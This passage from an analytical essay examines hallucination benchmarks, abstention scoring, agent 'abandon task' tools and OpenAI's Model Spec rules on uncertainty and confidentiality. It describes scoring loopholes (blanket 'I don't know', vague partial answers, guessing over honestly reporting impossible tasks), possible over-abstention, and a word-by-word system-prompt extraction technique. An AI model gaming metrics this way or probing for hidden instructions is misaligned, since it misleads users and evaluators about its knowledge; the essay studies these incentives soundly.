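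Training on the published questions doesn't seem to explain the scores either. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

The next table breaks down five of these results. For Gemini 4 Carbon, accuracy is calculated from the net score and the hallucination rate. For the others, the hallucination rate is calculated from accuracy and the score.

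| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Old questions:* Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 40% | 7% | 13 | 85% |
| *Old questions:* GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| *Old questions:* Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 | 63% |
| *New questions:* Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| *New questions:* Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

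A model can rank higher in this table by knowing more or by declining questions instead of answering them wrongly. Claude Fable 5 ranks above Gemini 3 Pro largely because it knew more, although it also declined somewhat more often. Gemini 4 Carbon got nine fewer questions right per 100 than Fable 5.1 but still ranks above it, because it declined more than a third of the questions and made very few errors.

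Which of the two is better depends on the penalty:

| Penalty λ | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon break even at a penalty of about 0.54. Fable 5.1 would be the better choice for a pub quiz, where the penalty is lower, and Gemini 4 Carbon would be much better for drug doses, where it is higher. The published ranking uses a penalty of 1 for questions on law, health and software alike, but few real uses have exactly that penalty. The calculation also assumes that neither model changes its behaviour when told the stakes, though the models Kalai and colleagues tested with stated penalties did change theirs to some extent.

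Gemini 4 Carbon's abstentions look well chosen, since about 93% of the answers it did give were right. But that figure is far above the score's 50% threshold, so the model may be too cautious, declining many questions it had a 60% or 70% chance of getting right. Forcing it to answer the questions it declined would settle this, but the scoreboard includes no forced answers.

It also doesn't show what produced the caution. Google could have used a ternary reward, trained the model to report its confidence, fine-tuned it on examples of "I don't know" or added a separate filter. These methods fail in different ways, as the training experiments showed, so a customer who knew which one Google used would have a better idea of what to check. Some scores may also come from more than one model. The label on the Fable 5 result includes "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests that another model could answer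 in its place.

### What answering nothing earns

MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in two of the 2026 tables, at 1%. A model that small can't store many obscure facts, so it almost certainly declined nearly every question. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the new questions, at 4%. It was not among the top three on net score, which implies that it got at most about 48% of the questions right.

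The hallucination rate also counts toward a more prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The current version combines nine tests and gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. The last row below applies those weights to both older and new results.

| | Answers nothing | GPT-5 (high) | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
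| Accuracy | 0% | 39% | 57% | 59% |
| Net score | 0 | −10 | 20 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 0% | 81% | 86% | 11% |
| Points towards the Intelligence Index (of 15) | 5.0 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 10.3 |

A program that printed "I don't know" 3,000 times would earn a third of the available points, slightly more than GPT-5 would with its 2025 results. Its net score would be 0, which would have put it ahead of 36 of the 40 models in November 2025. The net score now guards better against blanket abstention, because the leading models score far above zero.

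The rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%. If it then answers ten of the declined questions correctly, it still makes 20 errors, but its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%.

In extreme cases this affects the combined points too. A model with 70 right answers, 25 wrong ones and 5 abstentions earns 7.83 points, but would earn only 7.79 if it had answered one of those 5 questions correctly. Partial answers create another loophole, because they count in the rate's denominator but not as errors. A vague reply that the grader marks as partial therefore lowers the rate as much as an honest "I don't know".

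The 5% is still a reasonable idea. Kalai and colleagues argue that separate hallucination tests have little effect as long as hundreds of accuracy-only tests reward guessing, and that the main scoreboards have to change. Artificial Analysis has added a reward for abstaining to its main ranking. The net score would be a better basis for that reward than the hallucination rate, because a model that never answers gets a net score of zero.

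### Two OpenAI models with the same accuracy

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document released with the model, has an especially clear comparison of two small models on SimpleQA. The last two rows are calculated.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Right minus wrong | −51 | −4 |
| Hallucination rate | 99% | 33% |

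The older model has slightly higher accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. The newer model's caution seems justified, because GPT-5-mini, apparently the same model, did badly when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess on the questions it had been declining.

Without that instruction, however, it declined 63% of the test questions instead of 52%, and its accuracy was 16% instead of 22%. A published abstention rate therefore applies only to the set-up in which it was measured, and a different prompt or setting can change it by ten points or more.

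More recent launch figures are harder to interpret. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the figure had been changed to 2% within about three hours. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also lowered, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of performance.

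Neither version of the number is comparable with the rate from Artificial Analysis. Astra led that table but was not among the three models with the lowest rates, so its rate there must have been at least 13%. A model could get a rate of 2% by knowing nearly all the answers, by declining often or by facing easy questions. Readers need the share of questions declined, and preferably the questions too, to tell these cases apart.

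### An exit for agents, with a warning attached

Artificial Analysis also gives agents an explicit way to abandon a task. In AA-Briefcase, a test that simulates several weeks of office work and makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, an agent can do this by calling a tool, but it must give a brief reason. The prompt lists missing inputs, an unavailable dependency and an incoherent request as valid grounds, then adds: "Do not use it to escape difficulty."

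Unlike the WebArena hint, this exit has stated conditions and requires a reason, which discourages agents from using it as a loophole. But the agent can't ask anyone for the missing input, so stopping doesn't help it finish the task. Artificial Analysis also grades only the files that an agent submits. An agent that correctly reports an impossible task thus seems to earn nothing, while one that submits a plausible guess might get some credit, so the scoring discourages honest use of the exit.

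A related test, GDPval-AA, has a similar exit, but its prompt gives two different conditions for using it. One passage reserves the exit for tasks that can't be completed, while another allows it as a last resort if the agent can't make "any meaningful progress". An agent stuck on a feasible task would meet only the second condition. The difference resembles the one between a question whose answer is undetermined and one whose answer is unknown to the model.

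Other tests by the company penalise made-up claims but give no credit for declining to answer. In Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks, a material hallucination cancels all the credit for otherwise perfect work. An agent that has done the job well therefore has a strong reason to leave out a doubtful claim, but an agent with nothing worth submitting loses nothing by guessing.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

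OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to Kalai and colleagues, it states that expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. They rank a right answer first, no answer second, and a wrong answer last.

A ranking like this is compatible with any penalty above zero for wrong answers. A model that answers at 5% confidence and one that answers only at 99% could both follow it. A developer can use such rules to reject accuracy-only scoring, but choosing a threshold requires a specific penalty, or at least an idea of how bad a mistake would be.

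Under the Spec, too, a model can express uncertainty within an answer instead of declining. In the October 2025 version's example of a user who gets dizzy on standing up, the approved reply explains the most likely cause, says that there are others and suggests when to see a doctor (OpenAI, 2025). A flat diagnosis breaks the rules, and a refusal can too. When a user asks about Tiananmen Square, OpenAI marks the reply "that's beyond my current scope" as a violation.

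OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

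### When the rules call for a false "I don't know"

The 2025 version of the Spec also describes situations in which a model should claim not to know something it knows. By default, a model must not mislead people by making false statements or withholding important information, but developers can override this with explicit instructions. In one example, a company has built a chatbot named Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to say that it doesn't know whether it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI marks the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" as compliant, but warns that a company that uses the model to mislead people may be breaking OpenAI's usage policies.

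Confidential information is the other exception. Suppose a system message forbids the word "delve" and marks that instruction as strictly confidential. If a user asks what the instructions are, the model can refuse, because it would refuse that question whatever the instructions were. But if the user quotes a few words and asks whether the model recognises them, a refusal would confirm the guess. Someone could then recover the whole message by trying one word at a time and watching for refusals. The Spec therefore tells the model to answer as if it had never had the information.

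For cases involving confidential information, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission (an outright false statement), and revealing the information. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to dangerous knowledge. When a user describes steps towards a chemical weapon and asks whether the model knows of any use for them, the approved reply is that it isn't aware of any. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission, but the reply is a false statement if the model does know of a use.

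These are cases of concealment, the last of the four routes to loophole use, but here the developer has requested it. The exception is narrow and has good reasons behind it. OpenAI says such prompts are extremely unlikely in normal use, and the model is not allowed to lie to protect instructions that are only implicitly confidential. Mowshowitz's list of notable changes in the 2026 version includes a section on the rule against lying, so the details may have changed.

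Someone testing a deployed model can usually expose a false "I don't know" by forcing an answer, but the exception removes that check. In the "delve" example, the user finally demands a yes or no, and the approved answer is a false "NO".

### Rules and behaviour

Written rules are also weak evidence of what a model does. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. It describes the Spec as a "north star" that the company is still bringing its systems into line with.

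GPT-5.5's results on AA-Omniscience suggest how large the gap between a developer's rule and its model's behavior can be. OpenAI had said for months that expressing uncertainty was better than making a confident error, yet the model gave a wrong answer to about 86% of the questions it didn't get right. This doesn't prove that it broke the rule, because Artificial Analysis sorts replies into correct, incorrect, partial and not attempted, with no separate category for a wrong answer that came with a warning. If the year was wrong, "It was probably 1987, but I'm not certain" and "It was 1987" could both be marked incorrect, although only the second would have misled the user about how much the model knew.
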